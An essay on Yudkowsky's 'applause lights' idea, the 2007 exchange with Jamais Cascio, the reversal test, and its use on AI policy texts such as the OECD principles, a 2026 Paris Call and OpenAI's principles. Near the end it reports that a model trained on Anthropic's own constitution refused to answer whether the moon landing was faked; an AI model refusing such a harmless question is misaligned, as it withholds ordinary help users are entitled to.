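# Yudkowsky's "Applause Lights" and the critique of empty AI policy principles

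## The 2007 exchange and what "applause light" means

An applause light is a statement that serves to draw approval without proposing or asserting anything definite. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Applause Lights* (2007), a short essay about an exchange at a conference on artificial intelligence. Readers have since used the term to criticize AI principles, the general statements by governments, companies and international bodies about how people should build, use or govern AI.

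Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, named after the hypothetical moment when machines become more intelligent than people and the future stops being predictable. Ronald Bailey reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), an article for the magazine *Reason*, that some 600 people came to the second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007. Yudkowsky posted his essay on 11 September, a few days after the Summit.

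### At the microphone

One of the speakers had called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Yudkowsky went to the microphone and described two hypothetical projects. In the first, a group of democratic republics forms a consortium to build AI, and some interest groups get far more than their share of influence while others lose out, much as in any modern democracy. In the second, rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone on Earth, delivering phones to people who have none, and then do whatever the majority wants. He asked which project was more "democratic" and whether the speaker would feel safe with either.

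Yudkowsky writes that he wanted to find out whether the speaker trusted democratic politics as a practical way to make decisions or believed that voting is morally right in itself. Someone who trusts democratic politics should prefer the consortium despite its flaws, while someone who believes in voting itself will struggle to explain what is wrong with the basement project.

According to Yudkowsky, the speaker replied that the consortium scenario sounded like an editorial in *Reason* and the basement scenario like the plot of a Hollywood film. Yudkowsky asked what democratic process he had in mind, and the speaker named the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. When Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure like that, the speaker said he didn't know.

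Yudkowsky argued from this that the substance of democracy is the mechanism it uses to resolve conflicts between groups that want different policies. If every group wanted the same policy, people would simply cooperate and nobody would need democracy. The mechanism could be a direct majority vote, an elected legislature, or even an AI whose behaviour responds to voters, but a person who calls for a "democratic" solution with no mechanism in mind has not yet proposed a solution.

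Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a remark from "some dictator or other", who said his country was already democratic although a few factors were missing, "like the expression of the people's will". Commenters traced it to a 1981 interview in *Time* with Argentina's president, the former army commander Roberto Viola. Viola justified the label by saying that freedom and justice were the fundamental values of democracy and that both were in force in Argentina. If democracy consists of values and needs no procedure, a military ruler can claim to have it, and nobody can cite the lack of a vote as proof that he doesn't.

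What had the speaker done, then, by saying the word? Yudkowsky's answer was an image from television. A studio has a sign that lights up with the word "Applause" when the audience should clap. The sign carries no information about the show. A call for democracy with nothing behind it works in the same way, he wrote: it is less a proposition or a belief than a cue. (The mention of belief is gone from the book version of *Applause Lights*. That is an improvement, since a speaker can sincerely believe in something he has not specified.)

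An applause light is a statement that wins applause but proposes nothing. A promise to halve everybody's taxes next year may well win applause, but it isn't an applause light because it proposes something definite. Nor is a truism in the middle of a technical report, which proposes nothing but wins no applause. Because the term describes a kind of statement, it fits single words poorly, although LessWrong's *2007 Articles/Summaries*, a digest on the forum that hosts the essay, applies it to "democracy" and "freedom" on the ground that no one disapproves of them. Yudkowsky was more careful. He allowed that a sentence with no information of its own can have honest uses, such as opening a topic, and he reserved the label for cases where no specifics follow. He also suggested negating a statement as a quick test for these cases, and wrote a parody speech made up entirely of applause lights.

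The argument is weakest in its step from "no mechanism" to "no proposal". One commenter on *Applause Lights* objected that all politics resolves conflicts, so having a mechanism cannot be what makes democracy distinctive. In the commenter's view, democracy is distinguished by whose will the decisions should reflect, so "develop AI democratically" leaves the procedure open but still rules out a good deal, including oligarchy. That seems right, so the phrase has some content even when the speaker has no mechanism in mind. But Yudkowsky's consortium and his basement AI both take their orders, in some sense, from the people, and hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. A speaker who cannot choose between the two has left out most of what a listener would want to know before agreeing.

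### Cascio's side of it

Yudkowsky did not name the speaker, the futurist Jamais Cascio. *Closing remarks* (2010), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), introduces Cascio as a designer of future scenarios and a senior fellow of the institute. Cascio replied in the comments, asking Yudkowsky to be fair and identify the speaker so that people could find the recording and judge the exchange for themselves.

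According to Cascio, the essay left out the ends of two of his replies. After the line about *Reason* and Hollywood, he had added that both scenarios were caricatures, and that the consortium's messy process would bring critical benefits while the basement poll had important drawbacks. After "I don't know", he had said that the problem was unsolved but important, and that people needed to figure out how to address it. He denied that he had meant the talk to win applause. He had expected a semi-hostile response from the audience because he was arguing against a self-image of "rebel nerd" heroism that he saw in much of the field.

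The missing sentence about the scenarios matters because it briefly answers Yudkowsky's question. Cascio leaned towards the consortium, despite its flaws. Without that sentence, he seems to be dodging the question with a joke.

Yudkowsky conceded that the event had not gone exactly as he remembered it, and that anyone who downloaded the audio would hear Cascio bring up the Genome Project spontaneously. He wrote that he had withheld Cascio's name because using it felt like loading the sins of humankind onto one undeserving person. He stood by his argument and added an explanation, missing from the essay, of why speakers stay vague. He said he had been thinking of George Orwell's *Politics and the English Language* (1946), and he quoted its passage on the word "democracy". He argued that nobody can disagree with a bare call for democracy, any more than with apple pie, but once a speaker names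 a mechanism, listeners can picture the probable consequences and object to them. Speakers who want to avoid criticism therefore have every reason to stay vague and get applause. He did not accuse Cascio of much of this, since Cascio had at least said "Genome Project".

That concession goes further than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. His examples of specific mechanisms included Congress passing a law, an AI polling people by phone, and a large government-funded research project in which an appointed committee of eminent scientists has the final authority. The last looks very much like a description of the Genome Project. If that counts as a mechanism, Cascio had pointed to one, even though he could not say how it would handle a disagreement. It may have been a poor choice. An appointed committee is not obviously democratic, and another commenter cited a book on the project, *The Genome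 War*, as evidence that the groups involved never resolved their conflicts. But Yudkowsky was asking speakers to make suggestions concrete enough to face objections like these.

The talk itself is better evidence than either man's memory of the questions. The IEET published its text, in which Cascio proposed to "open source" the singularity by letting millions of collaborators examine and help create the software, look for flaws in it, and make the code reflect a wider range of interests. He reasoned that people leave their biases in the software they make, often without knowing. Users of a powerful AI would realise that it had some bias but might not be able to see which. Trust therefore depended on transparency, which in turn required openness. He admitted that accidents would happen and that a few people would try to do harm, but argued that the same was true under secrecy, which leaves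 fewer people able to respond. Two weeks later the institute announced the recording under the title *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007).

Plenty of people disagreed with this. In 2000 Cascio had debated Bill Joy, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, who wanted an international regime to control such technologies from the top down, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Cascio's *Open the Future* (2004) restates his side of that debate and adds proposals concrete enough to lobby for. Public institutions would run open software, most urgently for electronic voting, and publicly funded research would go into the public domain. The same dispute came up at the Summit. Bailey reported that the researcher J. Storrs Hall also wanted open-source AI, while James Hughes, the IEET's executive director, suggested that if AIs were that dangerous, perhaps only governments should own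 them.

Cascio also challenged his audience, which suggests that he was not seeking applause. The host institute's chief goal was "friendly" AI, and he told its guests that all their talk of friendly AI would be meaningless if the few hundred people present were the only ones to decide what that meant.

Yudkowsky was right, though, that Cascio lacked a mechanism. "We may not have an answer now", Cascio told the audience about how to democratize the singularity, and he said he suspected that they did not. Opening the source does not supply one. In a typical open-source project, the maintainers accept or refuse changes, and whoever loses the argument can copy the code and develop it separately. That works for disputes about a word processor, but everybody has to live with the results of every copy of an AI that transforms the world, so copying the code does not resolve the disagreement about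 what the AI should do. Cascio's 2004 essay also lacks a mechanism. He wrote there that the way to get decisions that serve everyone is to "let us all decide", but he gave no procedure for deciding.

Cascio's talk is a poor example of the applause lights it led Yudkowsky to name. Cascio made a contestable proposal about access, admitted a gap about decisions, and asked his listeners to work at least as hard on filling that gap as on building the technology. Admitting the gap showed critics what to criticize, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky accused vague speakers of doing. Some lines of the talk do deserve the label. Near the end, Cascio held out a future that is "wise, democratic and sustainable", and it is hard to see what anyone would do differently after hearing that. The bad example doesn't undermine the argument about mechanisms, which doesn't depend on who the speaker was.

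### Older versions of the idea

Sixty years earlier, Orwell made a slightly different complaint. He wrote that words such as "democracy", "freedom" and "justice" each have several meanings that nobody can reconcile. To call a country democratic is to praise it, so the defenders of every kind of regime claim the word and resist any definition that might force them to give it up. Yudkowsky's complaint is about speakers who have not settled on any meaning, rather than words that have too many. The two problems occur together in practice, because a word with many meanings lets each listener applaud the meaning they prefer.

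In the 1930s the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group that taught the public to recognise propaganda, listed a similar device, the "glittering generality", among the common techniques of propagandists. *How to Detect Propaganda* applies the term to the use of "virtue words", such as democracy, to identify a programme with virtue. According to a passage reproduced in Propaganda Critic's *Glittering Generalities*, the analysts objected to how propagandists used these words, not to the words themselves. A propagandist uses a glittering generality hoping that a warm mood will lead the audience to accept a programme, whereas an applause light may have no programme behind it.

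The group's own record is a caution to anyone who makes this kind of criticism. Drawing on its archived papers, Bauer (2024) argues in *Glittering Generalities* that the group claimed to stand above politics while conflating its progressive ideals with democracy itself. Calling an opponent's words empty is a way to dismiss a view without arguing against it, and Yudkowsky comes uncomfortably close to doing this with Cascio.

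In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes criticised the idea that parties compete along a single line from left to right. He separated position-issues, on which voters want different things, from valence-issues, on which nearly everybody wants the same thing and each party tries to associate itself with it. He would class Prohibition as a position-issue. Corruption is a standard example of a valence-issue, since no party campaigns in favour of it. Valence appeals still influence votes, because voters who all want honest government can disagree about who will provide it. Magyar, Wagner and Zur, in *Party strategies*, therefore use "valence" for matters such as a party's competence, integrity and unity. In Stokes's terms, Cascio's call for democracy was a valence appeal, while his call for open source took a position. Yudkowsky's essay mentions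 only the call for democracy.

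## Applying the reversal test to AI principles

To apply the reversal test, a reader negates a statement and considers whether anyone would seriously assert the result. If nobody would, the original probably carries no new information. In *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky tried this on "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI". The reversal, "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", sounds abnormal, so he reasoned that the original is probably the normal thing to say and that an audience learns nothing from it.

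Anyone who wants to use the test on a policy document can follow four steps:

1. Isolate a single sentence, or a single clause where one sentence makes several promises.
2. Negate it and change nothing else.
3. Ask whether anyone present would assert the negation. For a published text, that means anyone its authors are addressing.
4. If nobody would, look for specifics nearby before calling the sentence an applause light.

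The test is unfair without the fourth step, because people have honest reasons to say things that are uninformative in isolation. Yudkowsky noted that the line about balance can open a discussion, stress the importance of a specific proposal for balancing, or criticise a proposal that looks at only one side. He added that it can also teach an audience something by linking two familiar ideas, since people rarely have time to work out everything that follows from what they know. One commenter argued that reminders can be useful too, because people who know panic is bad may still panic, and may need to hear the obvious at the right moment.

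Another commenter made a habit of applying the test when listening to politicians, and also asked whether anyone was really considering doing otherwise and, if so, why. Asking why reveals the dispute, if there is one.

Yudkowsky was tempted to deliver his parody speech and see how long the audience took to start laughing. The speaker proposes to balance the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, to avoid the risks and realise the opportunities, and not to needlessly confront "entirely unnecessary dangers". Everyone must plan wisely and rationally, without technophobia or blind enthusiasm, and must think all this through before it is too late. One commenter had tried something similar as a school valedictory speech and gave up after about 15 seconds because of the laughter. Another imagined a favourite politician delivering Yudkowsky's version and was embarrassed to be nodding along. A third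 pointed out that the speech closely resembled an open letter that leaders of the AI field signed seven years later.

### The logic, with invented numbers

Imagine 200 speakers at AI conferences, half of whom have a worked-out plan. A listener who knows only this gives each speaker a 50% chance of having a plan. Suppose that 95% of the speakers with a plan and 95% of those without one say "we need to balance the risks and opportunities". Of the 190 people who say it, 95 have a plan, so hearing the sentence leaves the listener's estimate at 50%.

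A proposal that a named agency test every model before release might come from 40% of the speakers with a plan and only 5% of those without. Of the 45 people who make it, 40 have a plan, so hearing it raises the listener's belief that the speaker has a plan to 89%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two shares, which here is eight to one. The reversal test is a quick way to guess that ratio. If nobody would deny a sentence, then nearly everybody would probably be willing to say it, whether or not they have a plan, so the ratio is close to one.

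The reversal test can mislead in both directions. Nobody disputes that an incident report should state when the incident happened, but hardly anyone would say so without having tried to draft a reporting scheme. The statement therefore fails the test, yet it is good evidence that the speaker has a plan. A call for "democratic" AI passes the test if enough people oppose democracy. But if 30% of speakers with a plan and 30% of those without one make that call, a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the speaker had a plan should still think so after hearing it.

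### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The five that state values reminded a LessWrong commenter of Yudkowsky's parody, and the commenter reversed them one by one. The reversals are funny, but most are not negations of the originals.

A sentence of the form "AI should do X" has three reversals: AI need not do X, AI should not do X, and AI should do the opposite of X. Only the first is a plain negation, because it denies the original without adding a claim. The other two add claims, and with each added claim, fewer people are likely to defend the reversal. The table compares the commenter's reversals with plain negations, using the headings from the OECD's May 2024 update of the principles.

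| Principle | The commenter's reversal | Plain negation | Who might assert the plain negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI should disregard people and the planet and make growth unequal | AI need not make growth inclusive | Economists who would let AI raise output and leave distribution to the tax system |
| Human rights and democratic values | Designers should ignore the rule of law and always prevent human intervention | AI systems need not respect democratic values | Authoritarian governments |
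| Transparency and explainability | AI should be secret, so that nobody can understand or challenge its results | People need not be able to understand a result | Doctors who prefer an accurate diagnosis to an explained one |
| Robustness, security and safety | AI need not be safe, and people should ignore the risks | AI need not be safe | Hardly anyone |
| Accountability | Organisations should not be accountable for how their AI works | Organisations need not be accountable | Programmers who give software away "as is", without warranty |

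All five principles look empty under the commenter's reversals, since nobody advocates opposites such as unhappiness. Under plain negation, only the safety principle clearly looks empty. Each of the other four rules out something that some people want, even if it doesn't rule out much.

The commenter also considered only the OECD's values-based principles, not its five recommendations to governments. One of these is to invest in AI research and development, which someone who believes in small government could reject without embarrassment.

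Yudkowsky's own example has a milder version of the same flaw. The plain negation of "we need to balance" is "we don't need to balance", but he wrote "we shouldn't". Someone who thinks the risks of AI are imaginary could sincerely say the milder sentence. One line of the parody also has more content than Yudkowsky intended. The speaker wants the benefits of advanced technologies to reach "as many individuals as possible", and any company that charges for its best product is acting on the view that the benefits don't need to reach that many people.

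### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom.

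The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by reaffirming the signatories' "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available to all. Nobody would argue that AI need not be safe, secure or useful, so those three adjectives fail the test. "Widely available to all" passes, because plenty of people think the most capable models should be available only to a few. "Building" passes too, because people who want to halt the development of advanced AI would reject a common responsibility to build it.

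Without its qualifiers, the promise of outside testing is that developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. This passes the reversal test easily, because a company that does not want strangers examining its models could deny that it needs to support such testing. But the signatories promised this only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The negation of the qualified promise is that developers need not support outside testing even where it is appropriate. Nobody would say that, because "appropriate" already means roughly "where they should", so the qualified promise fails the test.

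The clause could have substance if the signatories had named someone to decide when testing is appropriate. The qualifier would then be an ordinary delegation, which is common in laws. The clause names nobody, so the decision presumably stays with the developer. A few lines earlier, the signatories as a whole commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation and no "where appropriate". That promise is stronger, but what it requires depends on the standards, so developers in a country without any have nothing to comply with.

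Stronger wording was available. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A developer can object to "mandatory", which shows that the word adds something.

The heading of the clause on incident alerts commits everyone to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the body the signatories "recognize the value of" two things. The first is strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents alike and share timely information about serious ones. The second is "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Reversing the second would mean seeing no value in even exploring whether a mechanism might help. A plain promise to tell governments about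 every serious incident within three days would have drawn opposition, including from any company worried about lawsuits or trade secrets. The clause contains no deadline and no threshold for "serious", and it names nobody to receive the alerts.

The signatories agreed only to consider having an alert system, but their text is not quite empty. It mentions "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals of serious harm", and it includes sharing between rival companies, so somebody clearly thought about what such a system should cover.

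Other parts of the Call are much more definite. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Each promise has an actor, a firm verb and a result that an outsider could in principle look for. A developer could also reject the shutdown promise as costly or premature. The Call is therefore a mix of applause lights and commitments.

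Summaries of the text soon dropped its hedges, so a hedged clause can win the applause that an unhedged one would deserve. Macron posted that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone, including one to better share alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, quoted the post, and the article's subheading says the companies promised outside testing, without the qualifier "where appropriate".

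The same article reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Call lacked enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared risk limits. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a CeSIA newsletter from before the meeting, argued for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new agency would set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respect them. CeSIA expected people to abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles.

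Lacking enforcement is a different fault from lacking content. The shutdown promise has content, but the Call provides no penalty for a developer who breaks it. The testing clause lacks both, and adding a penalty would not help much, since nobody could show that a developer had broken it. CeSIA's demand covers both faults, because its red lines would have to be specific before anyone could verify them.

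The copies also differ by one word. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy lacks "verification", perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft. Verification is the item most likely to draw an objection, since it implies that somebody will check the signatories' own claims.

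### Where the test goes wrong

A reader applying the reversal test can judge a sentence empty only because they have not met the people who reject it. In response to *Applause Lights*, one commenter objected that many people do refuse to balance risks and opportunities. Rule-based moralists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Radical pacifists such as Gandhi have been praised for refusing to weigh the risks and opportunities of war. Someone replied that such refusals make sense only for things close to a fundamental principle, and that nobody wants superhuman AI for its own sake.

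That reply overlooks people who would reject assessment altogether. As another commenter pointed out, someone who considers thinking machines an abomination would want everyone to stop assessing and drop the idea, while someone who sees AI as the only escape from an imminent catastrophe would want everyone to stop assessing and build it. A critic answered that both should weigh the consequences anyway. That may be right, but the test is about what people would assert, not what they should. The critic eventually admitted being wrong to claim that no one would ever say such a thing.

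The result of the reversal test depends on whose views the tester considers. A tester who considers only like-minded colleagues will often mistake disputed claims for applause lights. In a more recent example, "AI needs robust regulation" could easily pass for an applause light among European officials, but President Trump's administration opposes heavy regulation of AI. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions in Paris, although the United States did not sign.

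The test also misses what a speaker's choice of words reveals about their allies. A commenter compared two slogans about schools, one about giving children "the tools they need to be leaders in the 21st century" and the other about instilling "the values they need to make the right choices". Nobody would oppose either goal. Yet in the United States, the commenter argued, "tools" signals an alliance with teachers and support for public schools, while "values" signals a different alliance and party. A second commenter predicted more money for mathematics and science from the "tools" speaker and "faith-based initiatives" from the "values" speaker.

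The earlier arithmetic also applies when the listener is trying to guess the candidate's party. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of one party's candidates use the "tools" slogan and 10% of the other's do. A listener who initially thought the two parties equally likely would be 86% sure of the candidate's party after hearing the slogan, but would know no more than before about whether the candidate has a plan.

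The Paris Call can be read the same way. "Misalignment" and "loss of control" are terms used by people who worry about AI systems escaping human direction. In another clause, developers acknowledge both the danger of people removing safeguards from models and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development, in which companies let anyone download their models. That balance presumably suited Mistral and Hugging Face, two signatories that favour open models. A reader can learn more from the clause about who had to agree to it than about what anyone will do.

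A sentence can also pass the test and still propose very little. One commenter called democracy a "really bad example" for the essay because it has real opponents, including intellectuals who would like the United States to be more like China. If so, "AI should be developed democratically" passes, since some people would seriously assert that it need not be. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this, as he wrote that he had mistaken Cascio's call for a policy suggestion, and he offered the reversal test for applause lights that are "much more blatant". He had to ask follow-up questions at the microphone to find out how little Cascio's call settled.

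## Asking what a principle would decide

If reversing a principle doesn't settle whether it is empty, a reader can ask how people would resolve their conflicts under it, as Yudkowsky asked Cascio. It also helps to ask how the principle would change what people do now and who would lose by it.

Both come from a LessWrong post of December 2023 about Model UN, a school exercise in which students play national delegates and try to pass a resolution. The facilitator names a "best delegate", partly for speaking ability and social dominance, so players gain by talking at length even when their position would fit in a sentence. The post describes three kinds of empty proposal that result:

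- Applause lights, such as advice to consider the interests of all relevant stakeholders.
- Unspecified solutions, which hardly tell the listener what would change. One example is a task force to identify the best approaches to climate change.
- Solutions that ignore trade-offs, such as a new outreach programme with no mention of what it would cost.

A commenter suggested comparing these with real UN resolutions and quoted Security Council Resolution 2712, on the war in Gaza. Parts of it are substantive. The Council called for the immediate release of all hostages, which was plainly not the status quo, and asked the Secretary-General to report at its next scheduled meeting on the Middle East. But it also called for humanitarian pauses "for a sufficient number of days", and nobody could tell from that phrase whether a given pause had been too short.

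The questions need some care. The post's author conceded that sometimes nobody loses. A proposal can also settle a dispute without changing anything. "Testing should stay voluntary," for example, rejects what advocates of mandatory testing want.

### Soares's comments on Altman's draft

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked for this kind of detail earlier in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems generally smarter than humans. Soares later published his comments, along with blunter versions of them, next to the final text.

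In the draft, Altman wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of human will". Soares doubted that increasing everyone's power at once would lead to a wonderful future, much as spoiling a child is not the best way to raise one. Altman changed the phrase to "an amplifier of humanity", which Soares said sounded like an applause light. Soares rejected some readings of the new phrase but could accept those that amounted to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

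The new phrase is harder to disagree with because it is less clear. Soares had the impression that Altman sometimes reworded sentences to fit more people's views, including Soares's. Soares suggested an amplifier of "all the best parts of humanity", which is hardly an improvement because people disagree about which parts those are.

Altman also called for "great scrutiny" of all efforts to build AGI and "public consultation for major decisions". Soares agreed that the will of all humans should help determine where superintelligence steers the future. But he thought things would go badly if everyone voted for a favourite style of government and the AGI installed the winner, a scheme very close to the basement project in Yudkowsky's question to Cascio. He called Altman's sentence "kinda like an applause-light" and said a more detailed proposal would give him something to endorse or criticise,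 but Altman published the sentence unchanged.

In another request, Soares asked Altman to spell out his statement that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing models shifted. The published version specifies that the plans are those "around continuous deployment", but a reader still can't tell what would count as a shift.

Soares readily disagreed with a different line, in which Altman wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". He endorsed sharing the benefits, but giving everyone equal access to early AGI sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". Although the line doesn't specify how to share anything, it has enough content for an informed reader to oppose two of its three parts.

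### OpenAI's principles of 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, he promised to resist the concentration of power and wrote that key decisions about AI need to be made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just made by AI labs".

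Altman doesn't say which decisions are "key". They could include whether to train a more capable model, when to release it, what it should refuse to do, or where to build data centres. He doesn't name a process either. A national election, a citizens' assembly and an online survey all have some claim to be democratic, and they could easily produce different results. It is also unclear whom the result would bind. "Not just" leaves the labs with a share of the decision, so if voters wanted OpenAI to hold back a model it wanted to release, the principle wouldn't settle who should prevail.

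Comparing the principle with the status quo doesn't help much, because legislatures already pass laws about AI and a company could say the principle is satisfied today. OpenAI would obviously lose under a stronger version, because it would have to give up decisions it now makes itself. Altman doesn't name any decisions it would give up.

Altman's passage on adaptability is better. He writes that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment, in his usage, includes giving users broad latitude, and resilience includes society's defences against dangers such as AI-designed pathogens. A reader therefore knows which aim might give way, and that users would lose some latitude. Someone who thinks that companies should never restrict users for the sake of society's defences can object. Altman doesn't say who would make the trade or what would prompt it,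 but he promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, and outsiders can hold him to that.

In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that includes some real mechanisms. The company supports state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wants a comprehensive federal framework, once one exists, to override state laws on the same risks. These proposals would work through legislation, bind developers, and take some power from the states. The agenda leaves open what happens to a model that does badly in its evaluation.

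The agenda repeats the promise to resist concentrated power but omits the sentence about democratic processes. It does say that democracies will play an essential role in giving people a say over AI. It gives this as the reason for making OpenAI's technology "freely and safely accessible", but access to a product doesn't give people a say in decisions about it.

By November, OpenAI was discussing a decision that surely counts as key. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. This proposal is much more specific than "democratic processes". But an agreement among labs is not a democratic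 process, and if the labs alone settled the limits, they would be making exactly the kind of decision that Altman said in April they shouldn't make by themselves.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Part of the trouble is that people use the word for different things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four:

- Democratising use means making AI tools cheaper and easier for everyone to use, as Microsoft has promised.
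- Democratising development means letting more people build and modify AI. Stability AI did this when it let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about the other three.

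These aims can conflict. If the public wants to restrict a dangerous model, democratic governance requires restricting it, which makes development less democratic. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people need the tool, and others could use it to find new toxins. A small number of licensed users could run it while everybody gets the medicines.

The distinction also explains much of the 2007 exchange. Cascio's open-source proposal would have democratised development, while Yudkowsky was asking about governance. Seger and colleagues point out that Stability AI's chief executive made the same jump between the two. He gave his objection to an unelected entity controlling such a powerful technology as a reason for open-sourcing his models, but did not comment on who should make a decision with such high stakes.

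They argue that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. They also suggest that anyone who just means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". That advice is sound even if one rejects the argument for precedence, as a civil libertarian could because some freedoms shouldn't depend on what the majority wants.

Researchers are no more careful than companies. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that explicitly discuss democratization. In 59% of them, the researchers don't state what is supposed to bring democratization about, and in 75% they don't state what it is for.

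### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried out a definite process. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution" of written principles. For each prompt in a large set, a grader model picks whichever of two responses fits a principle better, and those choices shape the model in training. Anthropic's employees had put together the existing constitution. For this experiment, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe in detail, the public supplied another:

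1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical or unworkable, which left 275.
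4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other.
5. The researchers kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, and Anthropic (2023) gives the final count as 75 principles.

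Because the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a statement can fail even when most participants agree with it. Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to one group and 95% of them like a statement, but only 30% of the smaller group do. About 73% of all participants agree, yet the score is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, far below the cut-off of 0.723. The scoring gives each group something closer to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

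The drawback of the veto is that it left out what divided the two groups and kept only what they already agreed on. Anthropic's announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), lists two opposing statements among those that failed for lack of consensus. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Yudkowsky argued that people need democracy for exactly such disagreements.

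The principles that made it into the public constitution can also conflict. They include choosing the friendliest response and choosing the most objective one, but the model may not be able to do both when a user shows it a bad poem. The researchers admit that they left such trade-offs "up to the model".

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, to see what difference the public had made. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. Anthropic reported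 no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the models, although Huang and colleagues later reported a barely significant one for harmlessness. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

So the experiment had a real mechanism, but only for deciding how a chatbot should answer. Huang and colleagues say it did not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions. It also didn't bind Anthropic, though the company later used one principle from it, about disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count the experiment as an initial step and propose a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging later ones.

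Anthropic does not seem to have repeated the exercise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models as co-authors.

The closest successor is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, so it was clear that the company had the final say.

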